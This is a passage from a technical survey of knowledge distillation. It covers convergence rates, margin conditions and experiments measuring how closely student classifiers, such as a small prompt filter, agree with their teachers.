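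The same jump is useful when the teacher makes mistakes and the goal is accuracy against the truth. If the teacher gives a harmless prompt a score of 0.51, the mixture above gives the student a target of 0.48, which corrects the mistake. The true label can correct scores up to about 0.526 in this way, but a harmless prompt with a score of 0.9 still has a target of 0.855. If the student only has to copy the teacher, each correction counts as a disagreement. On both synthetic and real data, Ji and Zhu found that training on scores alone was not optimal with an imperfect teacher and that a small share of true labels reduced the error. They also calculated that true labels turn the student's weights toward the correct ones when the teacher makes more mistakes than the best student trained on true labels alone.

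### A student with fewer features

A small filter often gets less information than its teacher. *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation* (Xie, Schmidt and Duchi, 2026) analyzes a student that receives only some of the teacher's features. Both student and teacher are generalized linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression, and the teacher is the best such model on all the features. The student learns by stochastic gradient descent, with a new example at each step, and the trainer averages the weights over all steps.

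Xie and colleagues proved that the student converges to the same weights whether it learns from true labels or from the teacher's scores. The best linear teacher's errors are uncorrelated with each of its features, including those it shares with the student, so replacing the labels with its scores doesn't change the student's average gradient. The scores make the gradient vary less, so the student converges in fewer steps.

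After t steps, the error in the student's weights is about √(V/t), where V depends on how far the student's best scores are from its targets. This gap comes from both label noise and the missing features when the student trains on true labels, but only from the missing features when it trains on the teacher's scores. If label noise contributes three times as much variance as the missing features, for example, the student needs only a quarter as many steps with scores to reach the same accuracy. The error shrinks as 1/√t in both cases. V is zero only if the student can match every score, which is the setting of Phuong and Lampert.

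Xie and colleagues tested this on real data from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small images of clothing. The teacher used all the principal components of the images, and the students used 100, 300 or 500 of them. Students of every size needed fewer steps when trained on the teacher's scores than on true labels.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, allow the teacher to be imperfect. They study linear regression, in which the outputs are numbers and the error is the squared difference from the truth. The teacher learns from N true labels, and the student then learns from n of the teacher's outputs. Their theorem bounds the student's excess error by three terms:

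- **The teacher's error.** The student inherits it fully in the directions that it has learned and only weakly in the others.
- **The student's error in fitting the teacher.** This term goes to zero as n grows.
- **The mismatch between the two models.** It contains directions that the student could represent but the teacher can't, and directions that the student has not learned yet.

Unlimited data can't remove the error caused by a direction the teacher misses. But if the student lacks a direction altogether, the resulting error doesn't appear in the third term, because the theorem compares the student with the best model on the student's own features. The missing direction instead raises the error of that best model. It also acts like label noise during training, as in the analysis by Xie and colleagues.

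Wu and colleagues find that distillation can also improve an exponent, in this case that of N rather than n. They assume an unlimited transfer set and a true function too complicated for any of the models to fit fully. A teacher whose feature variances decay slowly then learns more directions from the same N labels than a student whose variances decay quickly. If the variances of successive features fall like k^(−2) for the teacher and k^(−3) for the student, the advantage of distillation over direct training grows at least like N^(1/6) in the simplest case, up to logarithms. That is a factor of ten for a million labels, ignoring constants. In a simulation with 100 features, a student trained on 500,000 of the teacher's outputs came close to the teacher's error and did better than one trained directly on the original 2,000 labels. These results concern how well the student learns the true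 function, and only the second of the three terms concerns how well it copies the teacher.

### Rounded scores

Exact recovery also requires exact scores, because a thousand scores can determine a thousand real-valued weights only if each score has unlimited precision. Interfaces often round the scores they return. The table compares a student that receives exact scores, one that receives scores rounded to two decimals, and one whose teacher uses 100 features beyond the student's 1,000. Each student fits the teacher's logits by least squares. All features are independent Gaussians of equal variance, and the additional features matter as much, on average, as the others. In the rounded case, the logits have a standard deviation of 1.

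| Examples | Exact scores | Two decimals | 100 features missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25% | 25% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 0% | roughly 25% | nearly 50% |
| 2,000 | 0% | 0.5% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0.2% | 10.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 0.02% | 9.8% |

When the scores are rounded or the student lacks some features, it does worst at n = d, where exact scores would let it copy the teacher perfectly. With 1,000 examples, the student can still fit every score, including the rounding errors and the effects of the features it can't see, and solving the equations greatly magnifies these errors. The student with missing features gets much worse between 500 and 1,000 examples, so strong monotonicity fails too. Using twice as many examples as weights removes most of the damage.

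After that, rounding leads to a slow rate with a small constant. The error in the weights shrinks like √(d/n), and near a perfect copy the disagreement is proportional to this error. The student with missing features can't get below 9.8% disagreement, but it approaches that floor at a rate of about d/n, because a slight deviation from the best possible student hardly changes the disagreement. This rate depends on the symmetry of the Gaussian inputs, which ensures that the student that best matches the scores also best matches the decisions.

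Phuong and Lampert give a version of their bound for n < d that allows for small errors in the weights, whatever the cause. It replaces p(90° − β) with p(90° − δ − β), where δ = √(2πε) radians for a relative error ε in the weights. A 1% error gives a δ of 14° but can rotate the weight vector by only about 0.6°, so this bound greatly overestimates the effect of the error.

Rounding does more harm when the teacher is very confident. With two decimals, every score above 0.995 becomes 1.00, so the student gets an inequality (the logit is greater than 5.3) instead of an equation. Every rounded score confines the logit to an interval, so a trainer can treat all the scores as inequalities and use linear programming to find weights that satisfy them. If these weights also match the teacher's decision on every training example, the guarantee for hard labels applies and the disagreement falls at least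 as fast as d/n, up to a logarithmic factor.

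## From matching scores to matching decisions

A linear student can recover its teacher exactly if both use the same features and the scores are exact. Most students only approximate the teacher's scores. A small score error changes some decisions but not others, so a fast rate for scores doesn't always give a fast rate for decisions.

Dao, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference*, proved a fast rate for scores that applies to many kinds of student. The student minimizes a loss that compares its outputs with the teacher's, such as cross-entropy or the squared difference between its scores and the logarithms of the teacher's probabilities. The theorem bounds how far the student ends up from f₀, the function in its model class that best matches each input's true class probabilities, rather than the teacher's estimates of them.

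### A fast rate for scores

The proof compares a student's real disadvantage against f₀ with the advantage it could gain by chance. *Localized Rademacher complexity* measures the chance part:

R(δ) = E sup (1/n) · Σ εᵢ·g(xᵢ), over all g in the class with ‖g‖ ≤ δ.

Each εᵢ is a random sign, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and ‖g‖ is the root-mean-square size of g. In the theorem, g is the difference in loss between some student and f₀. R(δ) is large if students within distance δ of f₀ can match random noise well. If g takes values between −1 and 1, the *critical radius* δₙ is the smallest δ for which R(δ) ≤ δ².

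Suppose the class is linear, with g(x) = w·x and d uncorrelated features of variance 1, so that ‖g‖ is the length of w. The w that best matches the noise has the same direction as the average of εᵢxᵢ, whose length is about √(d/n), so R(δ) is about δ·√(d/n). Setting this equal to δ² gives δₙ = √(d/n), and δₙ² = d/n. With d = 1,000 and a million examples, the critical radius is 3.2% and its square is 0.1%. If δ stayed at 1 instead of shrinking with the distance to f₀, the complexity would be √(d/n), which is the slow rate.

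Dao and colleagues prove that with high probability, and up to constants,

mean squared difference between the student and f₀ ≤ (δₙ² + teacher's error)/σ².

The teacher's error is the mean squared error of its probabilities, weighted by how sensitive the loss is to them. The number σ measures the curvature of the loss.

The fast rate depends on this curvature. A loss is *strongly convex* if it rises at least quadratically on either side of its minimum, so a student at distance δ from f₀ has an expected loss at least σδ²/2 higher than that of f₀. Noise can mask a difference of only about δ·√(d/n), which is smaller than σδ²/2 once δ exceeds a multiple of √(d/n). Students farther away than that therefore have a higher measured loss than f₀ despite the noise. Without strong convexity, the bound on the squared difference contains δₙ instead of δₙ², which is the slow rate.

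The class must also be convex, meaning that the average of any two students is also a student. With squared loss, the error of that average is below the mean of the two students' errors by a quarter of the mean squared difference between their scores. Two very different students therefore can't both have close to the lowest error in the class. This rules out the two-region case, in which the teacher flags everything, one student flags only region A and the other flags only region B. If each student scores 1 in its own region and 0 in the other, their mean squared errors are 49.5% and 50.5%, but averaging their scores gives 0.5 everywhere and an error of 25%.

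Linear students form a convex class, but small neural networks generally don't, because computing the average of two networks' outputs usually takes a larger network. Convexity isn't needed if the class contains an exact match for the target, since the slope of the expected loss is zero at that match.

Strong convexity applies to the student's output, not its weights, so complicated networks can satisfy it. But the degree of convexity varies widely. With two classes, the curvature of cross-entropy is p(1 − p), where p is the student's probability for one of them. This falls from 0.25 at p = 50% to 0.0066 at a logit of 5. Because the bound contains 1/σ², that drop makes the bound about 1,400 times weaker.

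Another constant in the bound grows if students can differ a lot from f₀ on rare inputs. If a student differs by 1 on 0.1% of inputs and agrees elsewhere, this constant multiplies the bound by about 32. Dao and colleagues can remove the constant, but then the bound depends on the steepest slope of the loss instead of an average slope.

### Errors that the student inherits

When the teacher and the student learn from the same data, copying can go wrong in two ways. Dao and colleagues constructed an example of each.

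In the first, the teacher *underfits*. All inputs have the same true probabilities, and the teacher estimates them by dividing the observed frequencies by 1 + λ, where λ is about n^(−1/4) for n examples. With a million examples, λ is about 0.03, so the teacher's probabilities are about 3% too low. The student copies this mistake, which gives its log-probabilities a squared error of about 0.001. The true labels contain enough information to reduce that error to about one in a million. As n grows, the student's error shrinks like 1/√n, although a rate of 1/n is possible.

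In the second case, the teacher *overfits*. It returns the observed label at every training input and a weighted average of nearby labels everywhere else. It is accurate on new inputs, but the student learns only from its outputs at the training inputs. Suppose a class has a true probability of 70% at every input, and the trainer replaces zeros with 0.001 so that their logarithms exist. A student that can only learn a constant should learn ln(0.7), or −0.36. Instead it learns the average of the teacher's log-probabilities, which are 0 for 70% of the examples and −6.9 for the rest. That average is about −2.07, the logarithm of 13%, and adding more examples doesn't correct it.

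The remedy for overfitting is *cross-fitting*. The trainer divides the data into, say, ten parts and, for each part, trains a separate teacher on the other nine. The student then learns from the scores each teacher gives to the part left out of its training data. When the teacher and student share data, the critical radius depends on both their classes. Cross-fitting removes the dependence on the teacher's class, and the radius becomes about √(d·log(n)/n) for a student class of capacity d.

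For underfitting, Dao and colleagues use *loss correction*, which moves each target toward the true label. When the student matches logarithms, the full correction replaces ln(p̂) with

ln(p̂) + (y − p̂)/p̂,

where p̂ is the teacher's probability for a class and y is 1 if the example belongs to that class and 0 otherwise. Suppose p̂ is 20% and the true probability is 30%. The uncorrected target is −1.61. The corrected one is 2.39 for three examples in ten and −2.61 for the others, or −1.11 on average, much closer to the true value of −1.20. But the division by p̂ makes the targets very noisy for unlikely classes. If p̂ is 0.001, a single positive label raises the target by 999. Dao and colleagues therefore weaken the correction where its noise would outweigh its benefit.

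They tested both methods on five tabular datasets, with random forests as teachers and students. On credit data from FICO, with a teacher of 500 trees, cross-fitting raised the student's AUC by up to four percentage points. (AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one.) On census data, with teachers limited to shallow trees, loss correction helped consistently, and some students did better than their teacher. On CIFAR-10, with data augmentation switched off to make the teachers overfit, the two methods improved a small network's accuracy by up to 1.5%. All these results measure performance against true labels, so they support the diagnosis of what goes wrong but don't measure how fast a student approaches its teacher.

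### A bound on the generalization gap

Li and He (2026), in *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation*, also take the truth as the target, but they compare the two training procedures instead of the function classes. Their quantity Kₙ measures how much the distribution of the teacher-labeled data and the resulting student differs from that of the real data and the resulting teacher, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They bound the *generalization gap*, which is a model's expected loss on new data with true labels minus its loss on its own training data.

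If the teacher's gap rarely strays far from its average, with σ now measuring its typical deviation, the student's gap is at most

teacher's gap + σ·√(2Kₙ).

For teachers whose training is stable, σ is on the order of 1/√n, so the bound has a slow rate if Kₙ stays constant. Kₙ can also grow in proportion to n, for instance when the student is too simple for the teacher, and then the second term doesn't shrink.

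The *central condition* limits how often the teacher's gap falls far below its average. It follows from the assumption behind the upper bound if the average gap is positive and the constant η below is small enough. In other work, conditions of this kind remove the square root from upper bounds and so produce fast rates. Here the condition gives a lower bound instead. The student's gap is at least

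c·(teacher's gap) − Kₙ/η,

where c and η are constants from the condition. Suppose the teacher's gap is 1%, σ is 0.1% and Kₙ is 10. The upper bound on the student's gap is then 1.45%. With c = ½, the condition allows η = 10,000, and the lower bound is 0.4%. So the condition limits how much better than the teacher the student's gap can be, unless the two procedures differ a lot, but it leaves the square root in the upper bound.

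Neither bound is very informative about copying. If a teacher errs on 24% of inputs, a perfect copy of it has zero error on teacher-labeled data and 24% error against the truth, so its gap is 24% even though it never disagrees with the teacher. Kₙ is also infinite if training can produce a student that the teacher's training could never have produced from the same data, which is likely when the two have different architectures. Li and He have not yet tested the bounds experimentally. In their introduction, they credit Phuong and Lampert, and Ba and Caruana, with analyses in which distillation improves the rate from 1/√n to 1/n in some cases, but neither of those papers proves such an improvement.

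### When the teacher is the target

Much of this becomes simpler if the teacher is already trained and the student only has to copy it. The teacher's scores then replace the true probabilities in the theorem of Dao and colleagues, so the teacher's error disappears, loss correction is unnecessary, and the capacity of the teacher's class no longer matters.

The transfer set should still consist of fresh inputs. If a teacher returns the exact labels of its training examples, a student that copies it on those examples learns scores unlike those the teacher gives to new inputs.

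Let r be the mean squared difference between the student's scores and the teacher's, and let the score gap b² be the smallest value r can have in the student's class. For a convex class and squared loss, r is at most b² + d/n, up to constants and logarithms. The score gap limits how well the student can match the teacher's scores, just as the approximation gap τ limits how well it can match the teacher's decisions. If b is zero, the bound is loose for linear students, which need only d exact scores to match the teacher.

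### From score errors to wrong decisions

Suppose the scores range from −1 to 1 with the threshold at zero, and let s be the teacher's score and f the student's. If their decisions differ, zero lies between s and f, so the student's error |f − s| is at least |s|. Each disagreement therefore adds at least s² to the squared error, and the disagreements together add at most r.

Disagreements close to the threshold add the least. The margin condition, with exponent α, limits the share of inputs within t of the threshold to C·t^α. If the student gets all of these wrong, they add on the order of t^(2+α) to the squared error. Setting this equal to r gives t = r^(1/(2+α)), and the disagreement is at most on the order of

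r^(α/(2+α)).

We can also weight each disagreement by |s|, so that a wrong decision counts for more when the teacher was confident. If s is a true probability p rescaled as 2p − 1, this weighted disagreement equals the student's excess error against the truth. For example, passing a prompt that is harmful with probability 51% instead of flagging it raises the chance of an error from 49% to 51%, and s is 0.02. Since the weights near the threshold are at most t, the weighted disagreement is at most on the order of t^(1+α), or

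r^((1+α)/(2+α)).

For r = 0.001 and α = 1, the two orders are 10% and 1%. With scores spread evenly between −1 and 1, the exact worst cases are 14.4% and 1.04%. They occur when the student's score is off by just enough to change the decision on every input within 0.144 of the threshold, and matches the teacher's score everywhere else. Training is unlikely to produce such a student. If the errors are normally distributed and independent of the teacher's score, the disagreement is 1.3% rather than 14.4%.

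Audibert and Tsybakov proved the second bound for learning from noisy labels, where s comes from the true probability of a class. They also proved that the disagreement is at most on the order of e^α if no score is off by more than e. This bound is much stronger for large α, but it requires accuracy on every input instead of on average. The table shows the orders for r = 0.001 and, in the last column, a largest error of √r, or 3.2%:

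| Margin exponent α | Disagreement | Weighted disagreement | Disagreement if every error is at most 3.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 0.56% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 1% | 0.32% | 0.0001% |

If r falls like d/n, the first column falls like (d/n)^(α/(2+α)). This is faster than 1/√n only if α is above 2, and never faster than 1/n. At α = 1, for example, it is (d/n)^(1/3), which is slower than 1/√n. When the class contains the teacher's rule, the survival argument gives d/n from hard labels alone, so going through the mean squared score error gives a worse guarantee. The weighted disagreement falls faster than 1/√n for every α above zero.

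In the example with two regions, scores can converge quickly while decisions don't. If the trainer can mix the two students in any proportion, the best mixture gives weight 0.505 to the student that flags A and 0.495 to the other. These weights are also its scores in A and B, so with a threshold of 0.5 it flags only A. The trainer estimates the weights from the shares of the two regions in the sample, and after n examples the mean squared difference from the best mixture is about 1/(4n), a fast rate. After 1,000 examples this is 0.00025, but the student still flags the wrong region 38% of the time because the best mixture's scores are only 0.005 from the threshold.

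### Gaps around the threshold

Suppose the teacher's score is never within γ of the threshold, a condition called a *hard margin*. Each input on which the student and teacher disagree then has a squared error of at least γ², so they disagree on at most a fraction r/γ² of inputs. For r = 0.001 and γ = 0.4, that is 0.6%. If r falls like d/n, so does this bound. Once every score error is below γ, the student and teacher agree on every input.

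The last fact can lead to exponential rates. *Multiclass learning with margin* (2022) points out that when s comes from the true probabilities of two classes, a hard margin means that one class has a probability of at least ½ + γ/2 on almost every input. With γ = 0.4, that is 70%. A trainer who sees 100 noisy labels for the same input and takes the majority is wrong with probability at most e^(−8), or 0.03%. With 200 labels, this bound falls to one in nine million. The estimate of the 70% is still off by several percentage points, but the decision depends only on which side of 50% the estimate falls on.

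Audibert and Tsybakov extended this to inputs that never repeat by averaging labels over a small neighborhood. If the true probability changes smoothly, a neighborhood of fixed size is enough for the excess error to fall exponentially. They report that Koltchinskii and Beznosova had already proved an exponential rate in 2005, with a different estimator and a stronger smoothness condition. *A Case of Exponential Convergence Rates for SVM* (2022) explains that most such proofs bound the largest score error, because an exponentially small chance that this error exceeds γ implies an exponentially small excess error.

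For a fixed teacher, a simple student can learn at an exponential rate from the teacher's decisions alone. Suppose the inputs are divided into cells small enough that the teacher's score varies by less than 2γ within each cell. Inputs with different decisions have scores at least 2γ apart, so all inputs in a cell get the same decision. A student that stores one decision per cell can be wrong only in cells with no training examples. With 1,000 equally likely cells and 10,000 examples, the expected disagreement is at most 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%, whereas the ratio d/n is 10%. The exponential rate comes from the gap and the smoothness of the teacher's score.

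Cells are only practical with few features, however. With ten features, ten intervals per feature make ten billion cells. Inputs must also fall in every cell reasonably often, since a rare cell may remain unseen for a long time. Audibert and Tsybakov likewise assume that the density of the inputs is bounded away from zero wherever inputs occur. There must also be an empty corridor between the flagged and unflagged inputs, because a smooth score can't jump from one side of the gap to the other.

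Limiting the complexity of the decision rule can't replace the smoothness of the score. Audibert and Tsybakov cite a lower bound by Massart and Nédélec for noisy labels, which shows that the optimal rate is about log(n)/n if the trainer knows only that there is a hard margin and that the best rule belongs to a class of finite VC dimension.

Without a gap, rates between 1/n and exponential are possible but of little use for filters. Audibert and Tsybakov give an example where the true probability is ½ at one point and falls off smoothly in every direction, so the best rule flags only that point. They also proved that, under their assumptions, rates faster than 1/n are impossible if a smooth probability crosses ½ inside the region where inputs occur. This limit applies to any filter that divides its inputs along such a boundary and learns from noisy labels.

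### Neural networks as teachers

Tepakbong, Zhou and Zhou (2025), in *Super-fast rates of convergence for Neural Networks Classifiers*, extended the hard-margin results to ordinary neural networks. Earlier exponential rates for neural networks applied only to networks so wide that they behave like linear models. For distillation, they prove that the excess error falls exponentially if the labels come from a teacher network that the student network can express. With a hard margin γ, the disagreement is at most the excess error divided by γ, so the disagreement also falls exponentially.

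The theorem assumes that training finds a global minimum of the loss, and the decline may begin only when n is extremely large. In the general bound behind the theorem, the exponent is n divided by 288·L^(2k), apart from factors that depend on the margin and the loss. L measures how strongly the network's outputs react to changes in its weights, and k, which is above 1, measures how flat the loss is near its minimum. With L = 100 and k = 2, n has to be about 29 billion for this fraction to reach 1.

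Hu, Shang and Cheng (2020) use "teacher" in a different sense in *Sharp Rate of Convergence for Deep Neural Network Classifiers*. Their teacher is a network of ReLU units, which pass positive values and replace negative ones with zero. It describes how the two classes are distributed, with a positive output where one class is more common and a negative output where the other is. No one can run this network, and the student is trained only on ordinary labeled examples, which are noisy wherever the classes overlap.

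Hu and colleagues assume a margin condition with α = 1, which they show holds with high probability for networks with random weights. If the student is at least as large as the teacher and makes the fewest possible mistakes on its training data, its excess error falls as n^(−2/3), up to logarithms, and no method can do better. This matches the order of the weighted disagreement, r^((1+α)/(2+α)), for α = 1 and r = 1/n. The later version of *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* shows that an excess error of e implies a disagreement of at most about e^(α/(1+α)), which here gives n^(−1/3). For a million examples, n^(−2/3) is 0.01% and n^(−1/3) is 1%.

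If the classes don't overlap, the excess error falls like 1/n. This is the case that resembles distillation, because a fixed teacher's labels contain no noise. However, the logarithmic factors in these rates can be as large as order (ln n)^(p²) for p input features. With three features and a million examples, that is about 10¹⁰, which far outweighs the reduction from n^(−2/3).

A corollary allows the student to be smaller than the teacher. A ReLU network divides its inputs into pieces and computes a linear function on each. Only the pieces on which the output crosses zero contribute to the decision boundary, and Hu and colleagues call these *active*. In one of their illustrations, a function of a single input has five pieces, three of them active. A smaller student can still express the teacher's decisions if the teacher has few active pieces compared with the number the student can form.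 A large teacher may therefore have complicated scores but a simple boundary, which a small student can match even if it cannot match the scores.

### When the best scores give worse decisions

Trying to match scores can then lead the student away from the right decisions. Suppose there are four equally likely inputs, at x = 0, 1, 2 and 20. The teacher scores the first two −1 and the last two +1, and it flags positive scores. The student's score is a straight line. A line that crosses zero at 1.5 makes all four decisions correctly, so τ is zero. But the line that best matches the scores passes x = 2:

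| x | Teacher's score | Best-fitting line | Best line that crosses zero at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −0.44 | −0.09 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| 2 | +1 | −0.29 | +0.03 |
| 20 | +1 | +1.10 | +1.13 |
| Mean squared error | | 0.60 | 0.68 |

The input at 20 causes the problem. A line steep enough to come close to the teacher's scores at 1 and 2 would be far too high at 20, so the best fit is a shallow line that crosses zero at 5.75. The teacher has a hard margin of 1, but the bound r/γ² only guarantees that the disagreement is at most 60%. The actual disagreement is 25%, and more examples bring the student closer to this line.

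By the triangle inequality, a student's disagreement with its teacher is at most the best-fitting student's disagreement with the teacher plus the share of inputs on which the two students differ. A fast rate for scores reduces only the difference between the two students. How quickly that difference shrinks depends on the margin of the best-fitting student's scores, which is 0.29 here and was 0.005 in the example with two regions.

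The scale on which scores are matched also matters. If the teacher gives a prompt a probability of 99.9% and the student gives it 99%, the probabilities differ by only 0.9 percentage points, but the logits differ by 2.3. A student that matches logits may use much of its limited capacity on such differences, which don't affect decisions at a threshold of 50%.

Cross-entropy doesn't solve the problem with the four inputs. If the teacher's scores are logits, they correspond to probabilities of 27% and 73%. A logistic student trained on these probabilities gives x = 2 a probability of about 43% and still passes it. On hard labels, the same student can bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero, but only by getting all four decisions right.

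## Trained networks: how closely students match their teachers

Most of the bounds on disagreement apply to the best-fitting student in a class and assume that training can find it. This is reasonable for linear students, because their cross-entropy loss has no poor local minima where training could get stuck. Neural network training has no such guarantee, so we need experiments to measure how closely real students match their teachers.

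In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues trained students on the teacher's scores alone. They measured *agreement*, the share of test inputs on which two models rank the same class first. Accurate classifiers agree on many inputs even if they are unrelated. For example, two classifiers with accuracies of 75% and 95% agree on at least 70% of inputs. As a baseline, they therefore also trained students on a separate teacher. These students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

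Copying worked in an easy case. The teacher was LeNet-5, a small image network that was about 85% accurate after training on only 200 handwritten digits. A student with the same architecture learned from the teacher's scores on 60,000 digits from MNIST and up to 700,000 images from EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters. It reached more than 99% agreement with the teacher.

The result was very different for ResNet-56, a deeper network, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The student again had the teacher's architecture, so the approximation gap τ was zero. It agreed with the teacher on fewer than 80% of test images, even after Stanton and colleagues had added 50,000 generated images to the transfer set. Students of a five-network ensemble did better, but the best of them reached only 86%. Results on film reviews and on ImageNet, a large photograph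 collection, were similar:

| Data | Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | One network | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% |
| IMDB film reviews | Five networks | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% |
| ImageNet | One network | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet | Five networks | 76.7% | 75.6% | 88.4% |

Classifying film reviews is the task closest to a filter's, since each review is either positive or negative. With a single teacher, the student's and teacher's accuracies differ by one percentage point, but the two models label 13.5% of reviews differently.

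### Too little data or failed training

Two problems can cause a student to disagree with its teacher. The student may match the teacher on the transfer set but not on new inputs, or it may not match the teacher even on the transfer set.

The ResNet-56 student mostly had the first problem. With 50,000 generated images, it agreed with its teacher on 95% of the transfer set but on fewer than 80% of test images. The theory doesn't rule this out, because the network has roughly 850,000 weights and the transfer set had about 100,000 images, which puts the bound d/n far above 100%. In addition, half of the transfer images were artificial, and the other half were the teacher's training data. In another experiment, Stanton and colleagues split the photographs in two and trained the teacher on one half. Students that learned from the half the teacher hadn't seen agreed with it more often, though on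 no more than about 85% of test images.

For ResNet-20, a smaller network, the main problem was the training itself. After 300 passes through the data, a student with the teacher's architecture agreed with it on only 79% of the transfer set. This rose to 83% after 5,000 passes. Agreement on test images was about 77%, so most of the disagreement was already present on the transfer set.

Stanton and colleagues then started the student partway between random weights and the teacher's final weights. Training still ended in a poor solution when the teacher's weights made up a quarter of the mixture, but at 37.5% the student reached nearly 100% agreement with the teacher. An exact copy therefore exists, but training doesn't find it from a random start. Starting from the teacher's *initial* weights made no difference.

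The survival argument covers only students that match every example, so it doesn't apply to a student that gets a fifth of them wrong. Let μ be the share of the transfer set on which the trained student disagrees with the teacher. For any student in the class, however the trainer found it, a standard bound on the disagreement is

μ + √(μd/n) + d/n,

up to constants and logarithms. This has the same form as the bound for a student that is too simple, with μ in place of τ. At μ = 17%, the bound never falls below 17%, even though τ is zero.

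A larger transfer set can even increase μ. As Stanton and colleagues added generated images, agreement between student and teacher rose on the test images but fell on the transfer set. When the researchers combined several ways of distorting the images, a student with the same architecture as its teacher agreed with the teacher on only 60% of the transfer set.

### Why these curves don't reveal a rate

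The LeNet-5 transfer sets ranged from 60,000 to about 758,000 images. Over that range, a disagreement proportional to 1/n would fall by a factor of 12.6, and one proportional to 1/√n by a factor of 3.6. Measurements at four sizes could distinguish these rates if all the images came from the same distribution. But the additional images came from EMNIST and the test images from MNIST, so the distribution changed along with n. On CIFAR-100, the largest transfer set was only about twice the size of the smallest.

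The problem is worse if the error has a floor, a level above zero that it never falls below. *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* (2020) points out that error plotted against sample size on logarithmic axes is a straight line only if the error eventually goes to zero. Suppose a student disagrees with its teacher on 20%, 15% and 12.5% of inputs after n, 2n and 4n examples. A fast rate with a floor of 10% fits these figures exactly. A slow rate with a floor of 5% gives the same figures at n and 4n, and 15.6% at 2n. On 10,000 test inputs, the sampling error is about 0.4 percentage points, and the ResNet-20 students varied by about as much from run to run, so the two curves are hard to tell apart at these sample sizes. At 100n, however, the fast rate gives 10.1% and the slow rate gives 6.5%.

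Even a clear exponent wouldn't identify its cause. *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) studies a learner that simply memorizes the labels it has seen. Suppose the k-th most common input has a probability proportional to k^(−(1+s)), as in Zipf's law for word frequencies. After n examples, the inputs still missing are mostly those with a probability below 1/n, which are those with k above about n^(1/(1+s)). Their total probability, and hence the error, is about

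n^(−s/(1+s)).

For s = 1, the rate is 1/√n, even though the labels contain no noise and the learner can express any rule. The fast rate d/n doesn't apply because the learner has infinitely many inputs to memorize, which makes its capacity infinite. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) derives the same exponent, and also derives an exponential curve for the case where the inputs are finite in number and equally common.

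Measured exponents can be far below one half. In *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2019) found exponents of about 0.36 on MNIST and 0.07 on CIFAR-10 for kernel methods, which are linear in a very large set of fixed features. Halving the error takes about seven times as much data on MNIST and 20,000 times as much on CIFAR-10.

### Boundaries and confidence

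Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, found that distillation barely increased students' agreement with their teacher on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Students trained without the teacher already agreed with it on at least 75% of these. Distillation increased agreement more on inputs unlike the transfer set.

In one experiment, the teacher learned digits from MNIST and from two variants, one with colored backgrounds and one with photographs behind the digits (MNIST-M). The students trained only on the original digits. To compare decision boundaries, Ojha and colleagues drew a plane through three random images and measured how far the two networks' decisions overlapped on points in that plane. A value of 1 means identical decisions. These are averages over 50 planes:

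| Test images | No teacher | Teacher's scores | Intermediate features | Contrastive features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original digits | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Colored backgrounds | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| MNIST-M | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

Intermediate features are the activations of one of the teacher's middle layers, and the student learns to reproduce them. The contrastive method makes the two networks' features more similar for the same image and less similar for images of different classes.

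Ojha and colleagues explain the gains with the linear case, where a student that has recovered the teacher's weights agrees with it on every distribution. These networks show a much weaker version of the effect, with overlaps of 0.80 or less on the new backgrounds. Most points in such a plane don't look like real digits, so the overlaps aren't agreement rates on real inputs. The experiment used only one transfer set, so it doesn't show how the results vary with n.

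*On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues, 2023) compared student and teacher input by input in more than 20 settings with images and text. In most of them, the student exaggerated the teacher's confidence. Where the teacher's confidence was low, the student's was often lower still, and in most of the text settings, where the teacher's was high, the student's was even higher. This often happened on the transfer set, and it also happened when the two had the same architecture, so a lack of capacity can't be the only cause.

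Their explanation comes from linear regression. Gradient descent learns weights fastest in the directions where the inputs vary most. After training time t, it has learned a share 1 − e^(−λt) of the weight in a direction with variance λ. A student that copies a partly trained teacher learns only a share of the teacher's weight, so the two shares multiply. Suppose λ is 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, and both models train until t = 5. The teacher learns 99% of the first weight and 39% of the second, while the student learns 99% and 15%. Phuong and Lampert avoid this effect by training until the weights stop changing.

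Doubling every logit can change a filter's decisions unless its threshold is 50%. For example, if the threshold is 90%, an input that the teacher scores at 85% passes. A student that doubles the teacher's logit scores the same input at 97% and flags it. Nagarajan and colleagues studied the pattern of deviations and didn't vary n to measure a rate.

### Newer studies that vary the amount of data

In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues trained students on as little as 2% as much data as their teachers. On CIFAR-100, with a tenth of the data, students reached 35% accuracy from true labels and 61% from the teacher's scores. With all the data, the figures were 74% and 77%. Replacing the scores with hard labels consistently reduced the gain. However, with 100 classes, the teacher's scores also rank the other 99, so a two-class filter may gain less.

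Agreement never reached 100%, and Lanzillotta and colleagues fitted no rate to it. Their accuracy figures do allow a rough test. The table below shows the distilled students' errors against the true labels, next to two curves, each with a floor, that pass through the measured values at 10% and 100% of the data:

| Share of data | CIFAR-100 error | 1/n curve | 1/√n curve | CIFAR-10 error | 1/n curve | 1/√n curve |
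|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 77.8% | 109% | 67.6% | 38.3% | 49.8% | 32.0% |
| 10% | 39.2% | 39.2% | 39.2% | 19.8% | 19.8% | 19.8% |
| 20% | 30.1% | 30.4% | 32.4% | 16.4% | 16.0% | 16.9% |
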